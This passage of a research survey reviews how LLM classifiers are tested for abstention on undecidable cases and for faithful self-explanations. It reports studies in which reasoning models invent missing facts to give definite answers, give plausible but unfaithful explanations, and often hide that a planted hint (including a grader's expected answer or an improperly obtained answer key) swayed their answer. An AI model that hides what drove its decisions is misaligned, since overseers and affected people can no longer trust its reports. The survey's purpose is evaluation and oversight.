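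| Gemini with gate | 9.4 | 12.7 | 22.1 | 59.7 | 106.7 |
| Lawyer checks everything | 0 | about 69 | about 69 | about 69 | about 69 |

The gate halves the wrong citations and adds only about 1% to the price of running Gemini. It has the lower cost once k exceeds about 1.1, but once k exceeds about 6, checking everything costs less than either system. Demir's own results at k = 10 similarly favour heavy review. For most pairs of models, the best policy sent more than half of the items to review and cut wrong citations to about 2% or less.

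The formula understates the lawyer's workload because it counts a flag as a correct answer when the holding is missing. Gemini alone answered "none" on about 22% of all items, but the formula counts only 3% as reviews. A firm that has to look up every flagged citation should count all of them.

With pplx-decider as a gate, GLM 5.3 Flash made wrong citations on 12.8% of items, fewer than Gemini alone, and cost about a ninth as much.

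Asking a generative model for its confidence did not help much by itself. In a pilot with 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna picked a holding in 60% of the undecidable ones, and its stated confidence in those picks averaged 91%. Rejecting every answer below 90% confidence cut wrong picks to about the same level as a decision-model veto did, but a user would need labelled cases to find a threshold that works.

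Demir also tested whether a firm could run such a check on its own computers, without sending client documents to an outside service. Before training, the open model Qwen3-8B had a wrong-pick rate of 21.8%, lower than Jev's, but only because it answered "none" to most items, including 58.1% of the decidable ones. After training on Jev's probabilities for 10,000 items, it behaved much like Jev, with a wrong-pick rate of 31.2% and a false-abstention rate of 24.6%. Training on the correct answers instead gave a higher wrong-pick rate (38.1%) but a lower false-abstention rate (7.2%).

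The generative models in the main test ran at their lowest reasoning setting above none, and most are their makers' cheaper models, so stronger models may do better. The test also covers only one way for an authority to be missing. In practice, a case may have been overruled, come from the wrong jurisdiction or not exist.

### Missing diagnoses

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, replaced the correct option with "none of the above" in 2,382 clinical questions. Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23 model configurations they tested, none of which reasoned before answering.

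| | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, correct option replaced | Replaced, only questions first answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev 1.14 | 77.7% | 66.3% | 71.0% |
| D3-27B (decision model) | 82.5% | 67.0% | 70.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 82.3% | 65.9% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 78.9% | 69.0% | 73.7% |
| Baichuan-M3 (medical LLM) | 72.1% | 51.1% | 54.8% |

A model that can pick the right diagnosis can still fail to recognise when it is missing from the options. When the right diagnosis was removed from questions that Jev had first answered correctly, Jev chose a wrong option 29% of the time (last column).

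"None of the above" was correct in every altered question, so a model that always chose it would have scored 100%. Kev-4B, one of the two models that improved, may have done so because it is biased towards such options. When Du and colleagues kept the correct answer and added an option to abstain, Kev-4B abstained on 24% of questions.

That second experiment concerns the other reason for abstaining, which is that the model may get a decidable case wrong. Most models rarely used the option to abstain, and it helped little. Jev abstained on 4.4% of questions. It answered 77.3% of the rest correctly, compared with 77.4% of those same questions when it could not abstain.

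*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* shows that a model can do better on one of the two error rates and worse on the other. Its 70 cases included 18 whose diagnosis was not among the options. GPT-6 Luna chose "none of the above" in 4 of the 18 and in none of the other 52. The decision model Laya chose it in 9 of the 18 but also in 32 of the 52, so it was slightly more likely to reject the list when the correct diagnosis was there. The rates are rough because only 18 cases lacked a correct option, but Laya was clearly not detecting missing diagnoses.

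### Missing facts

Deleting a fact is harder than deleting an option, because the tester has to know which fact the answer depends on. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to list the key facts in each medical exam question, choose the one whose removal would do most to prevent a correct answer, and rewrite the question without it. The paper's benchmark, MedAbstain, has four versions of every question, covering each combination of fact included or removed and abstention option included or removed.

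Altering a question does not always make it undecidable. Human annotators checked 49 altered questions and judged that a clinician should abstain on 38 of them. The Qwen models under review abstained on 5 of those 38 and wrongly picked an answer on the other 33 (87%). They also abstained on 2 of the 11 questions that a clinician could still answer.

The table gives abstention rates for models tested on questions from AMBOSS, a medical learning platform, without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning.

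| | Complete questions | Key fact removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.7% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 23.7% | 31.4% |
| Phi-4 | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% |

Removing the fact raised abstention by less than nine points in every row. Qwen2.5 7B abstained often when the fact was missing, but it abstained nearly as often when it had all the facts.

GPT-4.1 and the other three GPT models never abstained in any AMBOSS setting. This may be partly because the models were told that one option was correct and instructed to "make your best effort and select the correct answer". A recording fault is also possible, since GPT-4.1-nano scored only about 22% in some settings, which is close to chance, and a model that guesses would sometimes choose the option to abstain.

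Machcha and colleagues conclude that offering an option to abstain increases models' uncertainty more than removing a fact does. They measure uncertainty by the size of the conformal prediction set at a 90% coverage target, but adding an option can enlarge the set by itself. When GPT-4.1-nano reasoned step by step, its average set grew from 5.71 options to 6.71, an increase equal to the one option the researchers had added. So at least some of the measured increase does not reflect models recognising uncertainty.

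Outside medicine, models also had trouble with missing facts. *QuestBench* (2025) mixed complete reasoning problems with others that lacked one fact, and asked models to reply "not sure" to the incomplete ones. On planning problems, no model did more than 5% better than labelling problems "not sure" at random.

### Does reasoning make abstention worse?

The broadest test is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), with over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They include questions with missing facts, false premises or outdated information, questions of opinion, and questions whose answers nobody knows. The models replied in free text, and another LLM judged whether each reply was an abstention, agreeing with human labels 88% of the time.

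Kirichenko and colleagues measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained (100% minus the wrong-pick rate). Recall was nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions and close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Increasing Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference to recall.

The researchers isolated the effect of reasoning training by comparing two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek-R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5 32B. Reasoning training reduced abstention by an average of 24%, even on maths and science questions, where it improved accuracy. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy further but left abstention the same or made it worse. The models' reasoning often identified missing information, but the models then made it up and gave a definite answer.

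A likely cause is that this training rewards correct final answers and includes few problems where the right response is to decline. A separate comparison of copies of Tülu 3, released after each stage of its training, supports this explanation, since abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

The evidence comes from two pairs of models that are now old, and results for OpenAI's o1 at different levels of reasoning effort were mixed. MedAbstain found a similar but smaller effect in Qwen models. Turning on thinking mode lowered Qwen3 14B's abstention rate from 24% to 13% on complete questions and from 31% to 23% on incomplete ones. The model missed more undecidable cases but made fewer false abstentions, and the gap between the two rates widened slightly.

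Some newer models are better at detecting when the correct answer is missing. In Demir's test, GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, picked a holding in 86% of the undecidable items, compared with 67% for GPT-6 Luna and 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But neither Demir nor Du and colleagues let their models reason at length, so it is unclear whether reasoning still makes current models less likely to abstain.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a system prompt describing when not to answer raised recall with little loss of precision. Developers can easily try this, but it is unclear how much abstention depends on the prompt rather than the case.

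### How much of abstention comes from the prompt

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, tested models on logic problems whose correct answer was always either true or false. The current version of the study uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and average accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points.

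Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option from the problems on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% of these problems right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers conclude that the extra option, rather than genuine uncertainty, triggers abstention.

The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the models were abstaining sensibly on harder problems. Their accuracy on all the problems was about 79%, so the ones they abstained on were harder than average, and they abstained more as problems required more steps. By Chow's rule, abstaining when the chance of being right is 66% makes sense if an error is more than about three times as bad as a review. The random words are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model can work out what a third option beside "true" and "false" is for, and one reply described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for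 uncertainty.

The format of the question clearly matters, though. The same models rarely chose "Unknown" when it was a fifth option in multiple-choice questions, even when they scored badly. GPT-5.4-nano got 51% of one set of logic questions right, yet it abstained on only 5.6% of them. Developers therefore cannot assume that an abstain option will work the same way in a yes-or-no question about chest pain as in a five-level triage scale.

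Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, may affect larger models less. In the Gemma 4 family, it made small models answer "Unknown" much more often but had little effect on the models with 26 and 31 billion parameters.

### Do models follow an instructed threshold?

A developer can instead tell the model to abstain whenever its chance of being right is below a threshold, such as 75%. In principle, this covers both cases where the model is unsure and cases where no listed label is correct, since its chance of being right in the latter is zero. In practice, the small open models that Moon tested responded strongly to the words "I abstain" in the prompt and hardly at all to the threshold.

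Moon's other results show that the models' decisions to abstain were inconsistent. Under the plain scoring rule, without the "I abstain" line, the models on average declined 13.5% of questions at one threshold but answered the same questions at a higher one. For one model, the share was 40%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more often, but they abstained 5.5 percentage points less often.

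Wording affected abstention much more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, two paraphrases of the same rule led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A line that permitted abstaining but set no threshold led to a rate of 55%.

Larger models respond more to the instructed threshold but still do not comply with it. Moon cites an experiment by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues in which large models abstained more as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%.

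Training helped only partly. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and it then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a laxer threshold it had not been trained on. A version trained on four thresholds did better, answering fewer questions as the threshold rose (64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75). But the learned caution was fragile in both versions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt at a threshold of 0.75, the share of questions that the first version answered rose from 1% to at least 93%. Evaluators should therefore repeat missing-option and missing-fact tests with reworded instructions, and run them again whenever a developer edits the prompt.

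## Testing explanations by changing the case

The LLM's explanation in the chest-pain example was plausible but not faithful, which became clear only when a tester changed the message. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers often confused plausibility and faithfulness and should test them separately. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the reasons given with it are the real ones. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that setting.

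Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading explanations. Anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility. Even if users make better decisions with explanations than without, that does not prove the explanations are faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, although the highlighted text had nothing to do with the model's decisions.

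Every explanation simplifies the model's reasoning, so anyone who looks hard enough can find a case where it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want tests to measure how faithful explanations are on a given task, instead of declaring a method faithful or unfaithful.

### Deleting the words an explanation cites

If an explanation cites the words that mattered, deleting them should make the label less probable. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations, measure this in two ways:

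comprehensiveness = p(label | full text) − p(label | text without the cited words)

sufficiency = p(label | full text) − p(label | cited words alone)

Suppose the chest-pain message gives these probabilities:

| Input | Probability of "emergency" |
| --- | --- |
| Full message | 0.90 |
| Message without the three symptoms cited | 0.84 |
| The three symptoms alone | 0.50 |

This explanation does badly on both comprehensiveness (0.06) and sufficiency (0.40). If an explanation is faithful, the label depends on the cited words, so comprehensiveness should be high, and those words are enough to produce the label, so sufficiency should be near zero.

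Some methods rank every word by importance instead of citing a few. To test these rankings, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results. Deleting half of a text changes most predictions no matter which words are removed, so they also delete words at random for comparison. The table gives results for a classifier of film reviews built on BERT, a language model from 2018. It also shows how well each ranking agreed with the passages people had marked as evidence.

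| Source of the ranking | Comprehensiveness | Agreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.280 |
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.417 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.259 |

Attention weights measure how much the network draws on each word as it processes the text. Their ranking of words was more plausible than LIME's, since it matched people's choices much better, but it was less faithful, since deleting its top words changed the prediction less.

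Deleting words leaves broken text, and a classifier may react to the breakage as well as to the missing facts. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* how much this can distort the scores. They gave a film-review classifier a detector that recognised texts with missing words and then changed the probabilities to improve the score. Comprehensiveness for attention weights rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the predictions and explanations for ordinary reviews stayed the same. With the detector, even randomly chosen words scored 0.65, against 0.38 for LIME without it.

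A clinic's classifier is unlikely to contain such a detector. But the trick works because cut-up text is easy to recognise, so an ordinary classifier may also behave differently on it. Retraining the classifier on texts with missing words would reduce the problem, but then the test would apply to a different model.

The test can also fail when the facts overlap. If chest pressure and arm pain are each enough for "emergency", deleting either one leaves the label unchanged, although both matter. A tester should therefore delete the cited facts together as well as separately. Replacing them with something harmless, such as a sore ankle, also helps because the message still reads naturally.

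### Asking the model what would change its label

Instead of asking for reasons, a tester can ask the model for a counterfactual:

1. The model labels a case.
2. The tester asks it to change the case so that it would have given another label.
3. The tester submits the changed case in a fresh session, where the model cannot see its earlier answers.

validity = (changed cases that get the other label) / (all changed cases)

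Suppose a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease, and its explanation is that it would have predicted low risk at 110. The explanation is false if the model still predicts high risk at 110. If the prediction already changes to low risk at 130, the explanation is true but overstates how much his blood pressure has to change.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured both kinds of failure. They used three simple tasks with two to four features each: predicting income, house prices and heart disease. They ran each model on every combination of features, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, so they knew exactly where its label changed. This let them calculate

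excess distance = (distance to the model's counterfactual) − (distance to the nearest case with the other label)

on a scale where 1 is the distance between opposite extremes of the data. The table shows the results for OpenAI's o3, one of seven models from 2024 and 2025. Excess distance covers only the valid counterfactuals.

| Request to o3 | Validity | Excess distance, income | House prices | Heart disease |
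| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any change that reverses the label | 100% | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| The smallest such change | About 40% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

When researchers asked o3 to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, 46% of its answers were the largest house in the data, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. That answer is valid, but o3 could give it without being able to locate its own threshold. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little, and average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%.

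Unstable labels do not explain these failures. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of the model's failed counterfactuals failed under every wording.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about large models in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (September 2026). They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, with 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. Validity rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance.

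The tasks may account for the difference. Replacing "terrible" with "great" in a film review obviously reverses the review's label, whereas finding the age at which a model changes its income prediction requires knowledge of that particular model. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how close each edited text was to the original, not how far it went beyond the smallest edit that would reverse the label. An edit could therefore score well while changing more than it needed to.

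Their study also shows that a prompt can make explanations more plausible but less faithful. In one version, the model had to identify the key reasons for its label and then edit those parts of the text. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the evidence people had marked, but they reversed the label less often. A reviewer who judged the explanations only by reading them would have chosen the less faithful prompt.

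A valid counterfactual gives one change to the input that changes the label, but it may explain little about what produced the original label. A model could achieve perfect validity by replacing every emergency message with "I have a mild cold". Evaluators should therefore report the size of the change alongside validity.

### Does the explanation help predict other labels?

A faithful explanation should also help an observer predict what the model will do with similar cases. If a triage model explains that it chose "emergency" because of chest pressure, an observer should expect the same label for a similar patient who also has chest pressure. The test has four steps:

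1. The model labels a case and explains its label.
2. An observer sees the case, the label and a similar case, and predicts the model's label for the similar case.
3. The observer predicts again, this time with the explanation.
4. The tester runs the model on the similar case and checks both predictions.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, score the result by normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

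NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. Without explanations, the observer makes 30 mistakes in every 100 predictions, and the explanations remove 9 of them. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no benefit, and a negative value means the explanations make predictions worse.

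NSG becomes unreliable when the observer already predicts well. A rise in accuracy from 0.97 to 0.98 gives an NSG of 0.33, but in a test with 200 cases that is only two more correct predictions.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have successors. They used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. The cases in each pair differed in at most two features. Five other LLMs acted as observers. Every model's explanations helped, with NSGs between 11% and 37%. The average NSG was 43% on the diabetes data but only 6% on the moral dilemmas.

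Some explanations also led all five observers to the wrong prediction, and the researchers call these highly misleading. They made up about 15% of explanations from the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

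The rate of misleading explanations also depended on which feature differed between the two cases. On the breast cancer data, explanations were 1.8 times as likely to be highly misleading when the patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. On the income data, differences in race, sex or age did not raise the rate, so the researchers found no sign there that explanations concealed a reliance on those characteristics.

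### Do models know something that outsiders do not?

An explanation can help an observer even if the model has no knowledge of its own decision process, because it might remind the observer which symptoms usually matter. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table gives the average NSG for the top three models in each family.

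| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations were better in all five model families. The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Some of this advantage may come from models seeing their own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not reason before answering, also had a small advantage.

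That advantage accounts for only a small part of the benefit. Explanations from outsiders achieved 88% to 95% of the gain, so any capable model that sees the case and the label can provide most of what helps an observer. A high NSG shows that an explanation is useful for prediction, but it is weak evidence that the model has reported its own decision process.

Random variation also limits the score, because no explanation can predict a label that changes between identical runs. The researchers ran two models repeatedly and estimated a maximum NSG of 78% for Qwen3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. Both scored about 35%, so random variation explains only part of the shortfall.

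### Comparing stated importance with SHAP values

In credit decisions, the input is usually a list of features, such as income and debt, and a tester can measure how much each one affects the prediction. SHAP measures this by adding the features in different orders and averaging the change in the prediction that each one makes. It fills in features not yet added with values from other applicants.

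Suppose a model's average predicted chance of repayment is 0.80. For one applicant, the prediction is 0.70 given only her income, 0.60 given only her debts, and 0.40 given both. Income lowers the prediction by 0.10 if added first and by 0.20 if added after debts, so its SHAP value is the average, −0.15. Debts lower it by 0.20 if added first and by 0.30 if added after income, so their SHAP value is −0.25. The two values add up to −0.40, the difference between this applicant's prediction and the model's average.

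AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, compared SHAP values with what four small open models stated about each feature. The models predicted company bankruptcy, loan repayment and the expiry of financial licences. For each of 47 numerical features, they also stated whether its impact would be positive, negative or neutral. The researchers calculated SHAP values for 250 cases per task and checked whether they rose or fell as the feature's value increased:

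- Positive: the correlation is above 0.1.
- Negative: the correlation is below −0.1.
- Neutral: the correlation is between the two.

Guessing would match about a third of the time. The best model, Gemma 2 9B, matched on 50% of features on average, or 57% when it also had to give a reason. Qwen2.5 7B did no better than guessing, matching on 25% of features, or 29% when it had to give a reason.

These results are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than they seem. The question about each feature asked what impact it would have on the task, without referring to any case or to the model's own prediction, so a model could answer correctly about bankruptcy and still fail the test. Some of the models also had little predictive skill to explain. On the licence task, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B ranked cases worse than chance.

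AlMarri and colleagues suggest that the models infer a feature's impact from its name, for example by assuming that anything called "profit" must be good. A tester could check this by replacing the names with neutral codes.

A companion study of loan defaults, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), found better agreement between models' self-explanations and their SHAP values, although its abstract states that the two often fail to match. The study examined two features in detail for three models, and only one of the six comparisons showed a clear mismatch. Gemma 2 9B's explanation was that a higher debt-to-income ratio made repayment less likely, but at high ratios its SHAP values showed the opposite effect. A loan officer who relied on this explanation would misunderstand how the model treated the most indebted applicants.

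An alternative to SHAP that needs less computation is to remove one feature at a time from every case and measure how much accuracy falls. *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (Li, Xu and Li, 2025) used this method to rank features for nine models on 15 datasets, including several on credit, and compared the results with the rankings the models stated. On a diabetes dataset, GPT-4.1-mini's stated ranking seemed to reflect which features are associated with diabetes rather than which ones affected the model's decisions. The stated ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with how strongly each feature was associated with diabetes in the data, but −0.10 with how much the model's accuracy depended on each feature.

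This dataset has only eight features, so one correlation could easily be due to chance. Accuracy is a poor measure of what a model relies on, because label changes in opposite directions cancel out. Counting changed labels would avoid this. Two features may also carry the same information, as a loan's grade and sub-grade do, so removing either one has little effect.

### Are tests that change the input suitable for LLMs?

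*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing tests of this kind do not suit LLM self-explanations. The table compares the paper's objections with the design of the prediction test.

| Objection | How far the prediction test answers it |
| --- | --- |
| Labels and explanations can vary between identical runs | Repeated runs show how much variation limits the score |
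| Trivial changes in wording can change the label | Each dataset uses a fixed template, so only the facts differ |
| The model may ignore the text and rely on general knowledge | An explanation that cites irrelevant facts should mislead the observer |
| Altered inputs may be unnatural | The similar cases are real records |

Evaluators already have controls that address the first two objections. They can run every case several times and measure how often harmless rewording changes the label.

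The third objection partly supports these tests. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that if the label stays the same after a tester removes the cited words, this can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

The most serious objection to deletion tests is that they produce unnatural inputs. Using real records largely avoids this problem, but it requires many similar records with a few fixed features. Patients' messages rarely differ in only one or two facts, so a clinic would have to write the similar cases or have an LLM generate them, which could make the inputs unnatural again.

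Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that an LLM has no access to the process that produced its answer. In the prediction test, self-explanations did better than explanations from other models by about two to four percentage points. This is evidence against the claim, but the advantage is small and does not settle the question.

They set prediction tests aside in a footnote, arguing that such tests are based on both faithfulness and plausibility. This is partly right, because a plausible explanation from an outsider provides most of the gain.

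They recommend also judging explanations by actionability, meaning whether the explanations help people make informed decisions and act on them. They say actionability does not replace faithfulness, because "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon".

### Advice to people whose requests were refused

A faithful explanation can still lead to useless advice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, November 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets exceed the $100,000 limit and it owns a suitable home, either of which alone rules it out. Gemma 4 12B was given the rules and the application, and its output explained that the assets were over the limit and cited the correct regulation. If the family reduces its assets and applies again, it will still be refused because it owns the home.

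| Facts cited and then changed | Result of the new application |
| --- | --- |
| Assets | Refused, because the family still owns a home |
| Home | Refused, because the assets are still over the limit |
| Assets and home | Accepted |

Arunkumar V calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision without changing what the person asks for. When several reasons each justify the refusal, the explanation must cite at least one changeable fact from every reason. Citing a single reason is enough only if it shares such a fact with all the others.

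The study covered seven rule systems, including those for food assistance, student aid and software access. The rules determined each decision and the LLMs only explained it, so a program could calculate exactly which changes would work. In six of the seven systems, no single reason was enough in at least 95% of refusals with several reasons.

Twenty LLMs wrote 141,750 explanations. For refusals with several reasons, the share of explanations that were recourse-valid ranged from 23% to 70% for open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters, and from 92% to 99% for five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. For refusals with four or more reasons, the commercial models' average fell to 84%.

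Checking whether the stated reasons were true did not detect the failures. On refusals with several reasons, this check had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance. LLM judges rated the reasons in 84% to 89% of explanations as correct or nearly so. When the researcher instead asked judges whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna separated good explanations from bad ones with an AUROC of 0.97. Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67, so a judge needs testing before anyone relies on it.

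Asking the model for every rule that caused the refusal was the simplest remedy. It raised the share of recourse-valid explanations by 14 to 61 percentage points in the 14 open models that started below 90%. Asking the model to tell the person exactly what would need to change did not help the three small models tested.

Recourse validity counts an explanation as valid even if the person has to work out the right change alone, so Arunkumar V also had a program make exactly the changes that each explanation proposed. When 13 models wrote directly to the applicant, their advice worked in 8% to 56% of cases, although 37% to 95% of their explanations were recourse-valid. These figures are approximate because an LLM extracted the proposed changes and nobody checked the extractions by hand.

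Some applicants cannot change the outcome, for example because citizenship is one of the conditions. Explanations should make this clear to them, but the study did not measure whether the models' explanations did.

When an LLM makes the decision, there are no exact rules to consult, but the organisation can run the same test by making the advised change and resubmitting the case. This matters for any company that follows the European court's suggestion in the mobile phone case and tells people how a change in their data would have altered the result. The company should change only what the advice mentions, and submit the changed case several times in case the label varies between runs.

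### When the classifier gives no explanation

A tester can measure what a decision model's label depends on by deleting or replacing facts in the case, even when the model returns only probabilities. This works on any classifier, and a decision model's probabilities also show shifts too small to change the label.

SHAP also needs only inputs and outputs, but it takes many model calls. AlMarri and colleagues needed about 440 to explain one loan application with 21 features. At Jev's average price in the fourteen-system comparison, 440 requests of similar length would cost about 6 cents. The tester should then check the SHAP values by deleting the top-ranked features and comparing the effect with that of deleting random ones.

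A tester can also search for the smallest change that reverses the label. With only a few features, the tester can try every combination, as Mayne and colleagues did. At Jev's price, all 1,936 combinations in their heart disease task would cost about 26 cents. The result, such as "the label changes at a blood pressure of 128", comes from the classifier's behaviour and does not depend on whether a model can describe itself.

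An organisation may prefer to have a separate LLM write reasons for the decision model's labels. The prediction test can evaluate these reasons too, and other models' explanations did almost as well on it as self-explanations. But an LLM that does not know the rules behind a decision can give poor advice. When Arunkumar V showed Gemma 4 31B only the request and the decision, without the rules, the share of recourse-valid explanations fell from 97% to 58%.

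## Testing whether explanations mention what swayed the decision

A tester can also add an irrelevant detail to a case and see whether the label changes. If it does, the detail helped sway the label, and the tester can check whether the explanation mentions it, as a faithful one should.

### The planted-hint test

1. Run the classifier on a case and record its label.
2. Run it again with a hint that points to a wrong label, such as "The receptionist thinks this is routine."
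3. Keep the cases whose label moved to the one in the hint.
4. Count how many explanations in those cases disclose the hint's influence.

disclosure rate = (swayed cases whose explanation discloses the hint) / (all swayed cases)

Suppose a clinic adds a hint to 500 messages, 60 labels change to the hinted one, and 24 of the explanations for those labels disclose the hint. The disclosure rate, which most papers call the faithfulness rate, is 40%. But some labels change even between identical runs. If 10 labels change to the same wrong option when the clinic reruns the messages without a hint, the hint probably swayed only about 50 of the 60. The true disclosure rate could then be between 28% (14 of 50) and 48% (24 of 50), depending on how many of the other 10 explanations disclosed the hint.

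Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority figure. These features changed the models' answers, but the step-by-step explanations rarely mentioned them.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it, so length does not indicate faithfulness.

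*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 exam questions. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently disclose more.

A disclosure rate leaves out how often the hint worked. An organisation also needs to know

hidden influence = (share of cases swayed) × (1 − disclosure rate)

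The table applies this formula to Young's counts for the five hints that consisted of added text.

| | Cases swayed | Disclosure rate | Hidden influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 53% | 68% | 17% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 25% | 40% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48% | 75% | 12% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 22% | 73% | 6% |

Qwen has a much higher disclosure rate than Seed, yet hints secretly changed its answers slightly more often.

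### How the scorer changes the result

The method used to judge whether an explanation discloses the hint can matter as much as the choice of model. In the companion paper *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 swayed cases from model runs in February and March 2026.

| Scoring method | Disclosure rate |
| --- | --- |
| Keyword rules, such as "professor suggested" | 74.4% |
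| Keyword rules, then a vote by three LLMs on cases with no match | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 69.7% |

Keyword rules check whether the reasoning mentions the hint, while Claude had to apply a stricter standard and judge whether the reasoning presents the hint as a reason for the answer. If a model writes that a professor suggested B, then analyses the chemistry and reports that the analysis also leads to B, its reasoning meets the first standard but not the second. The middle method counts every keyword match and has LLMs apply the stricter standard only to the remaining cases, so its rate can never be lower than the rate from keywords alone.

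The difference depends heavily on the hint.

| Hint | Keywords, then LLM vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Stanford professor believes the answer is B | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose B in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Tags in the question list B as the answer key | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects B | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission, and it lists B | 88.4% | 79.4% |

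For the professor hint, 883 cases passed only the first method and 2 passed only the second. The methods agreed on 56.5% of cases, but their overall rates alone would produce 53.7% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is 0.06, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

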